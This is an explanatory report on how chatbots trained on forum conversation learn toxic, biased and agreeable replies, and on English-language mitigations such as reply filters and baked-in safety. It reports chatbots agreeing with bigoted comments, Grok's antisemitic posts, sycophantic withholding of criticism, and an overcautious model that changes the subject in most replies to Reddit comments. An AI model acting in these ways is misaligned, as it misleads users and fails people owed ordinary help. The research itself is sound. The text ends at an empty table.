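# Bias and harmful content in chatbots trained on web dialogue, and how far fine-tuning reduces it outside English

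## What web dialogue is and how chatbots are trained on it

Web dialogue is conversation that developers collect from internet forums, social media or chat logs and use to train chatbots. Most of it was written by people who did not expect a machine to learn from it, though a growing share is conversation between people and bots. Chatbots trained on it learn turn-taking, slang and small talk, which encyclopaedias and news articles mostly lack. It also contains insults and stereotypes, along with many replies that agree with them, and the chatbots reproduce some of this. Developers try to reduce the problem with filters and with fine-tuning, which is further training on better-chosen examples. They have done most of this work in English, but people talk to chatbots in well over a hundred languages, and researchers do not yet know how much of the improvement carries over to the others.

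### Predicting the next word

Present chatbots run on language models. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next word, or more exactly to every possible next token, which may be a word or a piece of one. Norlund and Stenbom (2021), in *Building a Swedish Open-Domain Conversational Language Model*, used a vocabulary of 52,000 tokens and wrote the probability of a whole text as a product:

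$$p(x_1, \ldots, x_n) = p(x_1) \prod_{i=2}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_{i-1}, \ldots, x_1)$$

Here x₁ to xₙ are the tokens in order, and the vertical bar means "given". Suppose a model gives "good" a probability of 0.01 as the first word of a message, "morning" 0.2 after "good", and "everyone" 0.05 after "good morning". The whole greeting then has a probability of 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.05, or one in ten thousand. During training, the model processes real text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make that text more probable. The Swedish model has 1.4 billion parameters, and training took 86,250 such adjustments over a week on 16 graphics processors.

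Conversation fits this scheme with no labelling at all, because every comment in a thread already has a real reply underneath it. Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, took the thread so far as the context x and the next comment as the target y, and minimised

$$-\sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The logarithm turns the product into a sum over the tokens of the reply, and the total falls as the model gives the real reply a higher probability. Neither formula has a term for whether a reply is kind, fair or true, and in both the correct answer is whatever somebody wrote next. To reply to a user, the finished model picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the reply is complete.

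### From pretraining to preference tuning

Developers usually train a chatbot in stages. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. After pretraining alone, the model can continue almost any document, but it is an unreliable assistant. It may well respond to a question with more questions, because many forum pages continue that way.

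The next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), keeps the same objective but uses a much smaller set of example replies for the model to imitate. For the chatbot BlenderBot, Roller and colleagues used four sets of conversations by crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. In one set, the workers got to know each other while playing assigned characters. In others, they responded to a partner's emotional story or discussed a topic with access to Wikipedia. The four sets contain about 460,000 utterances, compared with 1.5 billion Reddit comments in pretraining, but fine-tuning on them greatly improved the chatbot's conversational quality.

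In preference tuning, annotators, or now often another model, compare two replies to the same prompt and mark the better one. Training then makes the preferred reply more probable relative to the rejected one. In the older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a separate model to predict the annotators' choices, then use its scores as a reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate model and learns from the pairs themselves. Both methods give the model examples of what to avoid, which SFT does not. Training on polite replies makes insults less likely only indirectly, whereas a pair with an insult as the rejected reply trains the model directly against it. The chatbots of 2020 and 2021 described above had no preference tuning, which became standard for public assistants from 2022 onwards.

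### Where the conversation comes from

The dialogue models of 2019 to 2022 were trained mainly on conversation. Microsoft trained DialoGPT on Reddit threads, and Google trained Meena on 341 gigabytes of text, mostly social media conversation. The Reddit archive used to train BlenderBot ran to July 2019. To keep it in English, Roller and colleagues removed comments from forums known to use other languages and any comment that began with a character outside the basic Latin set. They also removed comments by known bots, comments with links, and very short or very long comments.

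Developers working in other languages needed other sources, and a single national site could provide much of the text. Norlund and Stenbom trained on Flashback, a Swedish forum that opened in 1996. They considered it arguably the country's biggest single source of general conversational text. Chinese teams gathered posts and replies from social media. The Korean company Scatter Lab used private messages, which raised questions about whether people had consented, as well as about what the messages contained.

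Today's assistants are trained on a far larger mixture of web dialogue, other web pages, books, computer code and text generated by other models. Forum pages enter the mixture through general web crawls and through contracts with the sites. The large companies do not publish their proportions, so outsiders cannot say how much of a current assistant's manner comes from forum threads.

Reddit's contracts show that its text still has a price. CJR's *Reddit Is Winning the AI Game* (2025) described the site as once having the reputation of "an unruly forum for toxic discourse". In February 2024 it announced a licensing deal with Google for $60 million a year, and by September 2025 the two companies were in early talks about a successor, according to Bloomberg's *Reddit in Talks to Strike Next AI Content Pact With Google* (2025). By July 2026, Reddit had discussed ending Google's access because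 Google's AI summaries were keeping readers away from the site, according to a report relayed by The Next Web's *Reddit may cut Google off from its content*. The same report said that Reddit's executives wanted the next deal priced by usage. Reddit also has a partnership with OpenAI, which Quartz (2026) confirmed covers model training. None of these reports specifies how much weight Reddit's text, now more than 25 billion posts, carries in training, or at which stage it is used.

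An AI developer does not need an outside licence to train on a social network's posts if both have the same owner. xAI trains its Grok models partly on public posts from X, and in April 2025 Ireland's data protection regulator opened an inquiry into this use of Europeans' posts.

Logs of people talking to bots are the newest kind of web dialogue. Two large public collections are LMSYS-Chat-1M (2023), which has a million conversations between website visitors and 25 models, and WildChat (2024), which was collected by offering people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to publish their conversations. The users' messages in such logs can be as rude as posts on any forum. The replies usually come from a model that has already been fine-tuned, so a model trained on the logs picks up an assistant's habits as well as the users'.

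### Toxicity, social bias and compliance with harmful requests

"Harmful content" covers several failures, three of which matter here. One is toxicity, which means insults, threats, slurs, hate and other text that a reader would find abusive. For example, a chatbot asked which film to watch tonight might answer that only an idiot would need help with that. Researchers mostly measure toxicity with a classifier, a model that scores a text from 0 to 1.

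Social bias is a systematic tendency to stereotype people or treat them differently by group, with or without rude language. For example, a chatbot is biased if the nurse in its bedtime stories is always a woman and the engineer is always a man, but a toxicity classifier would give each story a low score. Because one story can't establish a pattern, evaluators have to compare many replies, or compare replies to prompts that differ only in the group they mention.

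A chatbot complies with a harmful request when it helps with something it should refuse. For example, a user might ask how to get into a neighbour's email account, and the chatbot might reply with clear, polite instructions. Evaluators have to read the request together with the reply to judge compliance, because the same instructions might be harmless if the account's owner had asked for them.

A model can improve on one of these outcomes without improving on the others, mainly because fine-tuning has its strongest effect on situations that resemble its examples. Roller and colleagues report that the crowdworkers whose conversations were used to train BlenderBot were explicitly told to avoid toxic or biased language. Pleasant chat about hobbies and pets gives a model a pleasant tone to imitate, but it contains hardly any dangerous requests, and so hardly any refusals to copy. Training on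 thousands of refusals, meanwhile, may not change the probability that "she" follows "the nurse" in a story. The outcomes do overlap, since an ethnic slur is both toxic and biased, but a chatbot that politely declines to discuss one religion while chatting freely about another has low toxicity and an obvious social bias.

### Languages with little text

All three training stages need text, and languages differ widely in how much of it is public. A low-resource language is one with little public digital text and few labelled datasets (collections of texts that people have marked by hand, for instance as offensive or harmless), however many people speak it. The usual measure of public text is the archive of Common Crawl, a nonprofit organisation that saves web pages and gives away the copies. A large share of the pretraining text for language models comes from this archive. Common Crawl acknowledges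 that its data has always leaned towards English. In its July 2026 crawl, according to *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026), English was the main language of 40.6% of pages, Turkish of 1.3%, Persian of 0.70% and Arabic of 0.65%.

The number of people who speak each language explains little of this. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) compares languages' shares of an earlier crawl with their shares of the world's speakers. It also gives the volume of datasets on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish data and models.

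| Language | World's speakers (%) | Common Crawl pages (%) | Hugging Face dataset volume (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 18.5 | 42.1 | 57.4 |
| Chinese | 14.3 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Spanish | 6.8 | 4.4 | 0.2 |
| Arabic | 4.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| German | 1.6 | 5.7 | 0.3 |
| Japanese | 1.5 | 5.6 | 3.1 |

German has well under half as many speakers as Arabic but about eight times as many web pages. The last column somewhat understates the figure for every language, because multilingual datasets, which make up a further 35% of the volume, are counted separately. Even so, the drop from web pages to prepared datasets is steep for Spanish and German, which have too many web pages to be considered low-resource by that measure.

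A language can therefore have plenty of text but few labels. Persian is among the twenty most common languages in the crawl, and *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* argues that it is short of annotation, not simply of digital text. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark that sorts languages into tiers, also takes commercial attention into account. It puts Korean and Arabic in its top tier and Czech and Indonesian one tier below, although Czech and Indonesian have more pages, on the grounds that the leading laboratories have invested more in Korean and Arabic.

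Among the languages with the smallest shares, *M-GATE* lists Kyrgyz at 0.013% of pages, Tagalog at 0.010% and Khmer at 0.009%. There are roughly 4,000 English pages for each page in Tagalog, a language with tens of millions of speakers, many of whom write in English online.

Shares this small are also uncertain. Common Crawl assigns languages with an automatic detector that recognises 160 of them, so most of the world's languages have no figure. Common Crawl's *CommonLID* (2026), which introduces a test set for such detectors in 109 languages, reports that one system labelled an English citation about the names of Nigerian states as Dagbani, a language of Ghana. For a language with 0.01% of the web, a modest number of mislabelled English pages could distort the count. Another system classified a French blogger's greeting, typed in alternating capitals, as something other than language. Detectors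 may therefore also discard the playful spelling that people use with friends.

The content of the pages matters as much as their number. FineWeb2 is a pretraining collection built from Common Crawl for languages other than English. Its six largest languages, from Russian to French, supply about 60% of the documents, according to *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open multilingual model that draws on the collection. The model's developers selected the best documents by quality for 20 large languages and sampled at random for the rest, including Korean, which had 58 million documents. For smaller languages, the material is barely conversational. *FineWeb2* (2025) counts 1,868 combinations of language and script, and in 70% of them more than half the documents come from websites connected with the Bible or Wikipedia, mostly the Bible. A model can learn vocabulary and grammar from translated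 scripture, but very little about how people talk to each other online.

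## How a chatbot learns offensive and biased replies from conversations

A chatbot trained on conversation learns which replies tend to follow which comments. If forum users often answer a jibe about immigrants with another jibe, or just with "exactly", the chatbot becomes likely to give similar replies to such jibes. This follows from the training objective and from who replies on forums, so it can happen without anyone writing a hostile rule.

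### From forum thread to reply

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forum has 1,000 replies to comments mocking some group, and that 400 of them agree with the mockery while 600 do something else. Write q(r | c) for the share of replies of kind r after comments of kind c, and p(r | c) for the probability the model gives to that kind of reply. Leaving aside the exact wording of the replies, the average training loss on these comments is

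$$L = -\sum_{r} q(r \mid c)\,\log p(r \mid c)$$

The loss is lowest when the model's probability for each kind of reply equals that kind's true share of the replies. If 40% of replies agree with the mockery, a model that gives agreement a probability of 0.4 has a loss of 0.67 (using natural logarithms). A politer model that gives agreement a probability of only 0.1 has a loss of 0.98, so further training pushes it back towards 0.4. If most of the forum's users argued with the mockery, the same training would make the model argue with it too.

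Comments rarely repeat word for word, so the model can't keep a separate list of replies for each one. Instead, it makes similar predictions for comments with similar topics, wording and tone. A user who types a new insult therefore tends to get the kind of reply that followed similar insults in the corpus. The user's message takes the place of c in the formula. It determines which learned patterns apply without changing the model's parameters.

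In *Why So Toxic?*, Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2022) measured how much the incoming message affects the toxicity of a chatbot's reply. They gave two public chatbots comments from four Reddit forums and from the politics board of 4chan, a forum notorious for its toxicity. One was a small version of BlenderBot and the other was fine-tuned on Twitter conversations; both had been pretrained on Reddit data. The researchers scored each message and reply with Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, and counted scores of 0.5 or higher as toxic. About 8% of BlenderBot's replies to the 4chan comments were toxic, as were 7% of the Twitter bot's. For the Reddit comments, the rates ranged from about 1% to 3.6%.

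By their figures, the Twitter bot gave a toxic reply to 13% of the toxic comments from Reddit's politics forum and to fewer than 2% of the others. Messages that score below the toxicity threshold can also get toxic replies. Such messages preceded 62% of BlenderBot's toxic replies to 4chan, partly because they were much more numerous.

### Direct offence and offence by agreement

A chatbot can offend directly, for example by calling the user an idiot, or by agreeing with somebody else's insult. The otherwise harmless reply "I think so" becomes offensive when it answers a claim that all members of an ethnic group are violent. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) give that example in *On the Safety of Conversational Models* and call the behaviour toxicity agreement.

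Classifiers that see only the reply are bad at detecting offence by agreement. Sun and colleagues collected about 11,000 pairs of a message and a reply, in which every reply is acceptable when read alone but some are unsafe in context. They measured performance with F1, a score that is high only if a classifier finds most of the unsafe replies and raises few false alarms. Given the reply alone, Perspective scored 0.12 on the unsafe replies, while random labelling scored 0.48. The dataset is deliberately difficult because it leaves out openly rude replies. But a classifier that Sun and colleagues trained on messages and replies together scored 0.95 for toxicity agreement, so the context contained the information needed to detect it. Si and colleagues scored each reply by itself, so their 8% probably leaves out much of the offence by agreement.

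### ToxiChat

In *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) counted both kinds of offence in ToxiChat, a dataset of 2,000 Reddit threads written between May and October 2019. They added two replies to the end of each thread, one from DialoGPT and one from GPT-3, OpenAI's general-purpose language model of 2020. To get a conversational reply from GPT-3, they introduced the thread as a Reddit conversation and let the model continue it.

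Offensive comments are rare in a random sample, so the researchers drew only half of the threads at random. For the other half, they picked threads in which a classifier had flagged the last comment as offensive. In each half, 50% of the threads came from forums where offensive comments are frequent.

Five crowdworkers annotated each thread. They marked whether each comment or reply was toxic, rude or disrespectful, and towards whom. They also marked its stance towards every earlier comment as agree, disagree or neutral. Two votes out of five were enough for the final label of "offensive" or "agree".

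People replying to offensive comments agreed with them 41.62% of the time, compared with 12.89% for safe comments. DialoGPT and GPT-3 showed a weaker form of this pattern, each being almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one. Annotators judged 90.7% of the human replies that agreed with an offensive comment to be offensive too.

That overlap has probably inflated the 42%, because half the threads were selected for having a last comment that looked offensive, and comments that agree with an offensive remark are usually offensive too. Baheti and colleagues also ran their own classifiers over 5 million threads from a six-month period, and again found that Reddit users agreed with offensive comments about three times as often as with safe ones. The classifiers were weak at recognising agreement, and even after the researchers kept only confident predictions,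 about 27% of the replies to offensive comments remained ambiguous. But the threefold ratio appeared in every month, so it is better supported than the percentages.

The annotators often disagreed. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.42 for offensiveness and 0.22 for stance. Any two annotators gave the same stance label 85% of the time, but most replies are neutral, so two people who mark nearly everything as neutral will usually match. Alpha was lower still for the chatbots' replies, many of which made little sense; the annotators found about a quarter of DialoGPT's implausible. One member of the team also labelled 40 threads carefully, and the combined crowd labels matched these closely, with an F1 of 0.91 for offensiveness and 0.94 for stance. The sample is small, but the match suggests that combining five votes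 removed much of the noise.

### Why the objections are missing

On Reddit, people who reply to offensive comments agree with them more than people who reply to harmless ones do. Baheti and colleagues suggest that this is because users hesitate to engage with an offensive comment unless they agree with it. If so, most readers may dislike the comment but stay silent.

A made-up example shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose 1,000 people read a harmless comment, 150 agree with it, and the rest have no strong view. If one in ten of each group replies, 15 of the 100 replies agree. Now suppose another 1,000 people read an offensive comment and only 100 agree with it. One in ten of those 100 replies, but only one in fifty of the other 900 does, so 10 of the 28 replies agree. That is 36%, compared with 15% for the harmless comment, even though fewer readers agreed with the offensive one.

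In general, if a is the share of readers who agree, and the reply rates are r₁ for those who agree and r₂ for everyone else, the share of replies that agree is

$$\frac{a\,r_1}{a\,r_1 + (1-a)\,r_2}$$

When r₂ is much smaller than r₁, the share of replies that agree with the offensive comment can be large even if a is small. A model trained on these replies learns the 36% rate of agreement. It learns nothing from the 882 people who read the comment, did not agree and did not reply, because they left no text.

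Baheti and colleagues did not test the hypothesis, and a Reddit thread does not record the people who read it without replying. Alternatively, offensive comments may appear mostly in forums whose members share the sentiment, so that a is high from the start. The training text and its effect on a chatbot would be the same in either case.

### What a list of swear words misses

Removing threads with rude words from the training data does not fully prevent offensive replies. DialoGPT's developers did this with a long blocklist of offensive phrases, but annotators still found 179 of its 2,000 replies in ToxiChat offensive. Baheti and colleagues checked those 179 against a list of 378 rude words and patterns and found profanity in six (3.35%). GPT-3 gave 389 offensive replies, of which 154 (39.59%) contained profanity. Among the Reddit users' offensive replies, 66.47% did.

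The blocklist probably reduced DialoGPT's swearing, but GPT-3 also differs from DialoGPT in size and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the filter's effect. Excluding profane replies leaves DialoGPT with 173 offensive replies and GPT-3 with 235, a much smaller gap. A blocklist removes a thread that contains a slur but keeps a polite comment about women being too emotional to lead, along with the "so true" reply underneath.

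Across ToxiChat, both models were offensive less often than the human commenters. Some of that difference again comes from the sampling, because half the threads had to end with a human comment that looked offensive. In a separate test, Baheti and colleagues had chatbots reply to threads that all ended with an offensive comment. They included BlenderBot, which had been fine-tuned on polite conversations between crowdworkers. Classifiers judged the replies to 500 threads, and people judged two models' replies to 250 threads.

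| | Offensive, by classifier (%) | Agreeing, by classifier (%) | Offensive, by human judges (%) | Agreeing, by human judges (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 29.6 | 13.8 | 26.0 | 21.2 |
| GPT-3 | 41.0 | 18.6 | – | – |
| BlenderBot | 19.6 | 24.2 | 13.6 | 26.0 |
| Reddit users (other threads) | 29.8 | 21.0 | – | – |

Here GPT-3 did worse than the Reddit users and DialoGPT did about as well as they did, although the classifier made many mistakes on both models' replies. The human judges agreed with each other far more than the crowdworkers had. They found that BlenderBot was offensive about half as often as DialoGPT but sided with the offensive comment more often. Many of its replies were friendly and began with something like "I know, right?". Sun and colleagues also found BlenderBot the safest of three chatbots overall, except on toxicity agreement. They suggest that training for empathy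 may be the cause. A crowdworker listening to a partner's sad story should sound sympathetic, but a chatbot that copies this habit may also sympathise with someone who makes bigoted comments.

### Stereotypes in ordinary sentences

Barikeri, Lauscher and colleagues (2021) investigated in *RedditBias* whether DialoGPT had also absorbed stereotypes. They covered five types of bias, each with a disadvantaged group and a dominant one: Jews and Christians, Muslims and Christians, Black and white Americans, women and men, and LGBTQ and straight people. For each type, they took stereotypes from the sociological literature and searched more than three years of Reddit comments for sentences that applied them to the disadvantaged group. Annotators read nearly 12,000 of these comments and marked about 8,000 as biased. They also judged extracts of up to seven words on either side of the group's name,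 because a comment may quote a prejudice to reject it.

The test compares pairs of phrases. The researchers took a biased phrase, for example one calling Jews greedy, and made a copy with "Christians" in place of "Jews". They then compared the model's perplexity for the two versions:

$$PP(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

Here n is the number of tokens in the phrase x, and a lower perplexity means the model assigns the phrase a higher probability. They repeated this for roughly 240 pairs per type of bias. They counted the model as biased if the stereotyped versions had a significantly lower perplexity on average.

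DialoGPT showed significant bias for both religious types, but not for gender, race or sexual orientation. The gender result leaned towards the stereotype, while the race and sexual orientation results leaned slightly against it. Barikeri and colleagues believe that prejudice about race and sexuality mostly comes with openly offensive language, which the blocklist had largely removed. Religious stereotypes also occur in sentences with no offensive words for a blocklist to catch, such as those linking Islam with radicalism or Jews with playing the violin.

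The measure has limitations. A group's name may be more common on Reddit than its replacement, which would lower the perplexity of any phrase containing it, whether or not the phrase expresses a stereotype. The test also measures only the probability of isolated phrases, so a model could pass it and still agree with a user who expresses the stereotype being tested.

Barikeri and colleagues then tried four ways of removing the bias through further training, and two of them worked on both religious types. The simpler one fine-tuned DialoGPT on the biased phrases together with copies that swapped the groups. The other penalised the model when its internal representation of a word like "dangerous" lined up with the difference between the groups. Neither harmed performance on two dialogue tasks. However, on the three types where DialoGPT initially showed no significant bias, all four methods tended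 to overcorrect, for example by linking "criminal" with "caucasian".

### Agreement with users in newer models

All of these measurements describe models from 2019 and 2020, before preference tuning became standard, so they do not show how often a current assistant insults people. Pretraining still works in the same way, though, and newer models can still produce the old behaviour in some contexts.

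*Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) describes an experiment in which language models imitated users of X. About 5% of the users' own replies were toxic. Without examples of a user's posts, the models produced few toxic replies. When the prompt included toxic posts by the user, nearly all the models wrote replies that were mostly more toxic than the typical example, and larger models tended to exceed it by more. The models were told to imitate someone, so this is weak evidence about ordinary chat, but it shows that they can still write toxic replies.

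xAI's chatbot Grok did something similar in public in July 2025, when it posted antisemitic remarks on X. According to the company's statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, its instructions had told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. As a result, it reinforced users' leanings, "including any hate speech in the same X thread". xAI blamed these instructions rather than the underlying model, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reported. Czopek (2025), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, concluded that Grok's training had probably played a part as well. The two explanations are compatible, since an instruction to match the tone of a hateful thread can only work on a model that has learned how such threads continue.

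The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, ran a broader test. Its *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) covers more than 25,000 chats with six models between August and October 2025. Claude scored highest, with 80 out of 100, and Grok scored lowest, according to Gizmodo. All six had gaps, and they were better at rebutting old claims about Jews controlling the media than at countering extremist material. They did worst when asked to summarise a document, where some added arguments for a hateful theory but none against it. The scores measure how well models recognise and rebut harmful claims in categories the ADL chose, so a low score does not necessarily mean that a model agreed with the user.

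Most recent research looks at sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, whether or not their views are offensive. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models from 2024 and 2025 on posts from two Reddit forums, one where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute and one for unpopular opinions. The models first judged each post as a third person's account, then replied to it as a message from the user. On the posts about disputes, they withheld between 27.7% (Claude) and 46.3% (Llama) of their critical judgements when speaking to the user directly. They often became evasive rather than openly taking the user's side. An evasive reply to a bigoted post is better than agreement, but it still leaves the bigotry unchallenged.

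*Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) similarly found that newer models (Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini) agreed with users' stated views much less than the older ChatGPT-3.5 and Davinci, a GPT-3 model, and were neutral more often. The newer models' agreement still varied by language, particularly on subjects such as atheism and abortion.

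Imitation of forums can't explain all the agreement that remains. *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) points out that commenters on Reddit's forum for disputes often tell posters they were in the wrong, whereas GPT-4-class models tend to support them. Many researchers blame preference tuning because they think annotators reward flattery. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation on three open models whose developers had released a copy after each training stage. In one test, a user describes their beliefs and asks the model to choose between two positions, so guessing would match the user about half the time. The models sided with the user in about 72% of cases after pretraining alone, and in 80–92% after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In a test of advice on personal problems, SFT raised the rate of flattering or uncritical replies from 41–53%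 to 75–84%. Preference tuning increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four.

These results fit the BlenderBot case, where the polite example conversations seem to have made the model agree more than training on Reddit alone had. However, the results concern pretraining text as a whole and do not separate out forum threads. Not all sycophancy comes from training data, either. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), placing a matching user profile before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models, with no further training.

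## What filtering and fine-tuning achieved in English chatbots

Developers can try to reduce toxic replies when preparing the pretraining text, during fine-tuning, while the model generates a reply, or after it has generated one. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) tested methods at all four stages on BlenderBot and on smaller models of similar design. These models share most of their training data, so differences in their results come mainly from the methods.

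The researchers tested for toxicity in two ways. In the automatic test, each model replied to 2,000 excerpts from Reddit threads and 2,000 from conversations in which crowdworkers got to know each other, and an existing toxicity classifier flagged the offensive replies. In the hostile test, the models replied to 180 conversations in which crowdworkers had tried to provoke a chatbot, and three people judged each reply.

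### Polite fine-tuning

A comparison of BlenderBot before and after fine-tuning shows what the crowdworkers' polite conversations achieved.

| | Flagged in ordinary chat (%) | Flagged after Reddit comments (%) | Acceptable under hostile questioning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit pretraining only | 8.1 | 19.3 | 57.2 |
| With polite fine-tuning (BlenderBot) | 1.8 | 10.0 | 55.0 |
| Human replies | 3.9 | 16.5 | – |

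Fine-tuning removed more than three-quarters of the flagged replies in ordinary chat and almost half of those that followed Reddit comments. Roller and colleagues had found similar reductions in a version with only 90 million parameters, from 12.1% to 1.6% in ordinary chat and from 17.8% to 9.5% after Reddit comments. Fine-tuning made no clear difference under hostile questioning, where the gap between 57.2% and 55.0% amounts to four replies out of 180 and could easily be chance.

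The hostile test may also be slightly unfair to BlenderBot. The test's 180 conversations came from attacks on BlenderBot and five of its variants, not on the Reddit-only model, and crowdworkers became better at provoking a particular bot the longer they talked to it. Still, an improvement as large as the one in ordinary chat should have shown up.

The contrast probably arises because the polite conversations contain very little hostility, so most of the training examples similar to a contemptuous message are still Reddit threads. The polite examples can even do harm here. When one user said that old people were gross, BlenderBot agreed in a friendly tone and added that it liked going to the park with its dogs. Earlier tests had also found this chatbot causing offence by agreeing with users.

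### Reply filters

A reply filter is a classifier that developers place around a finished chatbot. Xu and colleagues trained theirs on about 150,000 Wikipedia comments labelled for personal attacks and 24,000 examples from crowdworkers. For 16,000 of the crowdworkers' examples, the workers had looked for wordings that earlier classifiers got wrong.

The filter checks the user's message and the chatbot's draft reply. If it flags either one, the chatbot changes the subject instead of sending the draft, picking the new topic at random from a list of 1,087. When a user talked about stealing from people in the park, BlenderBot without the filter replied that this sounded like a lot of fun, while the filtered version invited the user to talk about Cheetos.

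With this filter, the share of acceptable replies in the hostile test rose from 55.0% to 87.2%. With an older classifier as the filter, it reached only 78.2%, so the quality of the classifier matters a great deal.

To improve it further, the team collected conversations like those it had to handle. Crowdworkers chatted with a bot for 14 turns, tried to goad the bot into offensive replies, and marked each reply as safe or unsafe. Three other workers checked the labels. Many workers began by swearing, which existing classifiers already caught. The team then suggested asking open questions about sensitive topics instead, and these drew more unsafe replies. The collection contains 5,784 conversations with about 79,000 messages. Roughly 40% of the messages are offensive, and bots wrote a third of those.

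Training on these conversations raised the classifier's F1 on new hostile conversations from 61.0 to 80.8 (out of 100). A version given only single messages reached 78.3, so most of the gain came from the hostile examples and a little from the earlier turns. Filtering replies with the new classifier raised the share of acceptable replies to 94.4%.

In ordinary conversations with people, the new filter changed the subject in only 0.3% of replies, compared with 2.6% for the filter without hostile training. Judges who compared whole conversations had no significant preference between BlenderBot with and without the new filter.

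A separate filter for sensitive topics (politics, religion, drugs, medical advice, and sex and relationships) was more intrusive. It changed the subject in 8% of ordinary replies, and 63% of judges preferred the chatbot without it. Combined with the hostile-trained filter, it gave the best result in the comparison, 96.6%.

These figures are probably optimistic for real use. The training and test conversations came from the same kind of worker with the same instructions, but determined users will find other approaches. The judges were English speakers in the United States, so the scores reflect what they found offensive. Some failures are hard for any classifier to anticipate. For example, when asked whether it had a least favourite country, the filtered chatbot replied that it lived in the US and hated it there.

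A reply filter also leaves the underlying model unchanged. If a developer publishes the model, anyone who downloads it can run it without the filter. Those who keep the filter need the computing power to run two models.

### Baked-in safety

Xu and colleagues therefore looked for a way to use the classifier only during training. In their method, baked-in safety, developers run the classifier on the training conversations and, wherever it flags the last message or the reply, replace the reply with a change of subject. The model then trains on the altered conversations in the usual way and should learn to change the subject without the classifier.

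The main setting is how often the altered examples appear in training. At the lowest setting, the classifier flagged 7.5% of replies to Reddit comments, compared with 10.0% for plain BlenderBot, and the model changed the subject 0.2% of the time. At a middle setting, the classifier flagged 3.3% of replies, but the model changed the subject in 29.3%. At the setting the team chose for its human evaluations, the classifier flagged 0.9% of replies, and the model changed the subject in 66.1%.

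Some of that improvement would follow from evasion alone. If the model had changed the subject at random in 66.1% of cases, the rate of flagged replies would have been about

$$10.0\% \times (1 - 0.661) \approx 3.4\%$$

The actual rate was about a quarter of this, so the model learned to change the subject mostly where it would otherwise have been offensive. But it was far too cautious. When the team cleaned its Reddit data, only about 30% of examples had a flagged message or reply, and the chatbot changed the subject more than twice as often.

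The chatbot changed the subject after 0.2% of excerpts from the polite conversations and never in live chats with crowdworkers, so most users in the study would not have noticed. Judges found it about as engaging as plain BlenderBot. However, some people who want to talk about the things Reddit users discuss would get a random new topic in reply to two out of three messages. Judges liked the chatbot less when it gave a bland apology instead of a new topic, preferring plain BlenderBot to that version by 60% to 40%.

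In the hostile test, baked-in safety raised the share of acceptable replies from 55.0% to 75.6%, but using the same classifier to filter replies had achieved 87.2%. A version trained on altered replies from the start of pretraining did worse, at 68.3%, even though it changed the subject after 97.2% of Reddit comments.

Experiments with smaller models of 400 million parameters showed that later training can easily undo the effect. When a small model had been pretrained with altered replies, the classifier flagged only 0.05% of its replies to Reddit comments. The team then fine-tuned it on the ordinary polite conversations, which contain no sudden changes of subject, and the rate rose to 13.2%. Mixing enough altered examples into the fine-tuning brought the rate down to 0.2%. Polite fine-tuning had improved a model trained on raw Reddit, but here it mostly taught the model to stop changing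 the subject.

### Control tokens and blocked words

Control tokens are labels that developers attach to training examples. A classifier marks each reply as safe or unsafe, and the model learns what kind of reply goes with each label. In use, developers always supply the "safe" label. With small models, this reduced the share of flagged replies to Reddit comments from 16.1% to 6.1%. Supplying the "unsafe" label instead raised it to 74.4%, so the model had learned the difference.

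Style labels worked the same way, with 3.8% of replies flagged for "calm" and 81.4% for "hostile". But the calm style did not help against hostile users, with acceptable replies 60.0% of the time, compared with 62.2% for the same model without a style. Fine-tuning the full-size BlenderBot to use the safety label reduced flagged replies only slightly in the Reddit test, from 10.0% to 8.0%.

Another set of labels recorded whether a reply contained gendered words such as "she" or "king". When BlenderBot was set to avoid these words, it used about half as many, and flagged replies to Reddit comments fell from 10.0% to 5.3%. It did no better than before in the hostile test. This was the only method in the comparison that targeted social bias, and counting words is a weak measure of that bias because a chatbot that never uses "she" can still give different career advice to Emma and to James.

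The simplest method is to stop the model from generating any word on a blocklist. This eliminated the listed words, which had appeared in 1.7% of BlenderBot's replies to Reddit comments. The share of replies flagged as offensive fell only from 10.0% to 9.1% with one list and to 7.9% with another, because most of those replies contained no listed word.

### Cleaning the pretraining text

Xu and colleagues also tried two ways of removing offensive content from the Reddit training data. Utterance filtering removes a training example if the classifier flags the comment or the reply to it. Author filtering removes everything written by people who had more than 12% of their posts flagged.

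The table shows the results for small models after Reddit comments, and how many examples each method would leave from BlenderBot's 1.5 billion and from a corpus a thousand times smaller.

| | Share kept (%) | Left from 1.5 billion | Left from 1.5 million | Flagged after pretraining (%) | Flagged after polite fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
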